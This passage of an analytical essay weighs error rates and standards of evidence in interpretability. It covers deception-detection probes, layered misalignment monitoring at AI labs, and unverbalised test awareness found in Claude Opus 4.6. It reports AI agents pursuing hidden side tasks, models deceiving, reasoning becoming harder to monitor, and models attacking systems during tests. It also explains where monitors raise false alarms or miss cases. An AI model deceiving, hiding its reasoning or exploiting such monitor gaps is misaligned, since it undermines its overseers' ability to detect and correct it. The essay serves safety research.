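| False alarms per honest turn | Runs with false claims detected | Runs with any deception detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The last column combines three probes, one for each type of deception in the study. The samples are small. Only 37 runs had false claims, so 18.9% is seven runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%. Detecting all 37 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 90%.

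The columns also use different units, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn and detections per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if turns triggered alarms independently, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 15% of honest runs. The AUROC suggests a lower figure if it compares whole runs, because a value of 0.979 is then possible only if at most 2.6% of honest runs exceed the threshold that 18.9% of deceptive runs exceed. False alarms would then have to be concentrated in a few runs. Anyone deploying the probe needs the false alarm rate per run, which would be easier to report directly.

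Gemini models wrote the reports, but Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini transcripts. Their figures therefore show how well GLM-4.7-Flash's activations separate honest transcripts from deceptive ones, but don't show that the probe detects anything in Gemini itself.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents with hidden side tasks. The best AUROC was 98.7% in one set of environments and 98.0% in another. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for each agent detected more harmful steps than language models that read the agent's actions. They set these thresholds on the same steps used for the evaluation, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. In the environments with longer runs, they had to ask the agent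 specifically about a hidden side task, because broader questions caused too many false alarms. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

A probe can work better when it targets a narrower kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and recommends choosing one for each specific threat. On one dataset, a well-matched probe raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. However, such a probe misses more deception of other kinds, and the paper leaves each organisation to weigh this trade-off according to its tolerance for risk.

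When deception is rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector has the 94% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues found for enterprise customers. It flags 94 deceptive responses and 19,998 honest ones, so only about 0.5% of the alarms are real. By the cost rule, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile if a missed detection is more than about 213 times as bad as a needless review. That could easily be true if a missed detection means a serious security breach and a review takes a few seconds of computing, but it is less likely if each alarm shuts down a customer's work.

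A second stage, in which a reviewer checks the probe's alarms, reduces the burden. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 85 deceptive responses and 200 honest ones remain, so 30% of the confirmed alarms are real. This calculation assumes that the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe.

A detector can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, a probe might respond to evasive wording rather than deception. If the two nearly always occur together in the traffic it monitors, its measured error rates are still valid for that traffic. The explanation matters when the traffic changes, because the probe would miss a model that deceives in plain language.

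### Generating hypotheses

When the purpose is to find leads, accepting a wrong explanation wastes an experiment, while a correct explanation that is rejected may never be reconsidered. If the second error is counted as four times as bad as the first, the 36% limit on the false positive rate applies. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 of them correct, a test at this limit would pass 80 correct and 320 wrong ones. Only one in five of those that pass would be correct, which would be poor for published findings but, under the assumed weighting, is just good enough for a list of things to check.

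In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. The researchers then checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

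*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that this method can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation. These are serious objections to using a description as proof, but they matter less if it is used as a lead and someone actually checks it by other means. If a lead goes into a safety report unchecked, the 1:4 ratio no longer applies.

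### Combining tests

A researcher can lower either error rate by combining tests, but this usually raises the other. Suppose two tests each have a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, and their errors are independent. If an explanation has to pass both, the false-positive rate is 0.05², or 0.25%, and the power is 0.8², or 64%. If it only has to pass one, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the power is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The table also gives the probability that an accepted explanation is correct, again with a prior of 10%, and the highest cost ratio at which accepting it makes sense.

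| Rule | False-positive rate | Power | Probability correct if accepted | Highest C : R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 80% | 64% | 1.8 : 1 |
| Pass either of two | 9.75% | 96% | 52% | 1.1 : 1 |
| Pass both of two | 0.25% | 64% | 97% | 28 : 1 |
| Pass all of three | 0.01% | 51% | 99.8% | 455 : 1 |

Requiring three passes would satisfy the 99:1 ratio but reject almost half of the correct explanations. The either-or rule suits a search for leads because it misses only 4% of them.

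Requiring an explanation to pass two tests helps less when the tests tend to accept the same wrong explanations. Two tests that patch along the same direction can both accept a wrong explanation because of the same dormant pathway, even if one counts flipped answers and the other measures logit differences. Suppose 4% of wrong explanations pass both tests for a shared reason, and each test also accepts about 1% of the others by chance. Each test still has a false-positive rate of about 5%, but requiring both lowers it only to about 4%, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent. If the tests err independently on correct explanations, requiring both also reduces the power from 80% to 64%. An explanation that passes both is then 64% likely to be correct, the same as after one test.

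Tests are more likely to have independent errors if they intervene in different ways or don't intervene at all. Examples are a patch on new prompts, an analysis of which weights read from the direction, and a prediction about behaviour nobody has looked at yet. The same reasoning supports Nanda's case for keeping interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect safeguards. Interpretability may be no more reliable than behavioural tests, but it can still help if it fails in different cases.

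### "Not established" as a verdict

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence under which a failed test leads to the verdict "not established", so a correct explanation that fails the test isn't declared false.

The study tests whether a language model, when explaining an answer, reuses whatever caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. This sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The computation behind the explanations may not use the sentence about the expert, or it may use it without the explanations mentioning it.

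To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue inside the model and intervened on it while the model was explaining its answer. The standard compares every such effect with a matched null, an intervention built by the same procedure but without the identity of the variable under test:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0),

where Δ is the effect on the output, I_C the intervention on the cue and I_0 the matched null. Only the difference counts as evidence about the cue, because almost any intervention has some effect.

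In the strongest case, the result depended on the choice of null. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95). In all three repetitions, intervening on them changed the output more than intervening on random directions of matching geometry did, which would normally count as a pass. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it had nothing to do with which option the expert had named.

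The rules for the two outcomes are different:

- A positive result has to beat its matched null. The tested intervention and the null must also change the activations by similar amounts, and the comparison must isolate the variable that the claim names.
- A negative result means only that this intervention, at this place and strength, provided no evidence for the claim. The model might use the variable through another pathway.

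Researchers also have to choose where to intervene before seeing the effect, and analyse the final test data only once. Otherwise, they could keep trying new methods until one passed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but its edits differed in size and the comparison changed two things at once. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with these alternative explanations and doesn't change the criterion afterwards.

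The third verdict, "not established," is most useful when a test's power is unknown, as it usually is. When the power is known, this verdict discards information. If a test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a failure lowers the probability that an explanation is correct from 10% to 2.3%, so "probably wrong" would be a fair description. With 20% power, the probability falls only to 8.6%, so "not established" is more accurate.

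A verdict of "not established" also leaves a decision to make, since a developer still has to release the model or hold it back. The default should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. If tests have not established that a dangerous mechanism is absent, the developer should act as though it might exist. A researcher can leave a promising lead on the list even though it has not been established.

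### Validation first or usefulness first

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want strict validation before anyone relies on interpretability to evaluate a model. They want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one example, a system translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine and suspects that it responds to the word "doctor", which would indicate bias. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could just as well respond to men. A sentence that states the doctor's gender, such as "The doctor is the man", helps to show whether the neuron can respond to the stated gender instead. Acting on the claim before testing such cases could mean "correcting" a neuron that works properly.

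Researchers found a refusal feature with a sparse autoencoder trained on conversations, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Error rates measured only on conversations would have been wrong for other uses.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a concrete task. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what a given improvement meant. They learned more from testing them on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

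Their approach can produce its own kind of false positive. They warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They therefore recommend repeatedly asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal. They also hold research on tiny models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because its findings may not carry over to current models, a caution that applies to much of the evidence about error rates.

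*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work judged by task performance crowds out work aimed at understanding. This conflicts less than it seems to with the position of Nanda, Engels and colleagues, because they accept a falsifiable prediction as a task. If a researcher claims that a circuit causes a certain error, predicting which new prompts will trigger that error meets their standard and much of what Lee and colleagues ask for.

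The disagreement is over what success on a task proves. It is good evidence that a method works for that task, which is often all anyone needs. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, since researchers have successfully edited facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the rise from 0% to 8% is weak evidence about test recognition if subtracting any direction of the same size has a similar effect. Either way, a developer has learned something about whether the model can misbehave. To explain why it misbehaves, the developer has to rule out that other directions have a similar effect, so strict validation should come first for that purpose.

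### Current practice at the laboratories

In recent documents, the large AI companies put more weight on detection and investigation than on proofs of safety. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text could therefore lose power, and Lindsey wants monitors that inspect activations to compensate.

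The team also investigates incidents in which a model has already misbehaved, such as by attacking real computer systems during tests, to find the cause. If investigators accept the wrong cause, their repair can leave the real one in place. This use is therefore closer to assurance than to generating leads, even if the investigation begins with a long list of possible causes.

OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026). A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come next, followed by a human response. This arrangement suits a detector that takes little compute but raises many false alarms, since the later layers can dismiss them. But they can't catch a case the probes miss unless something else flags it. OpenAI evaluates the system on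 recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has testers try to evade it.
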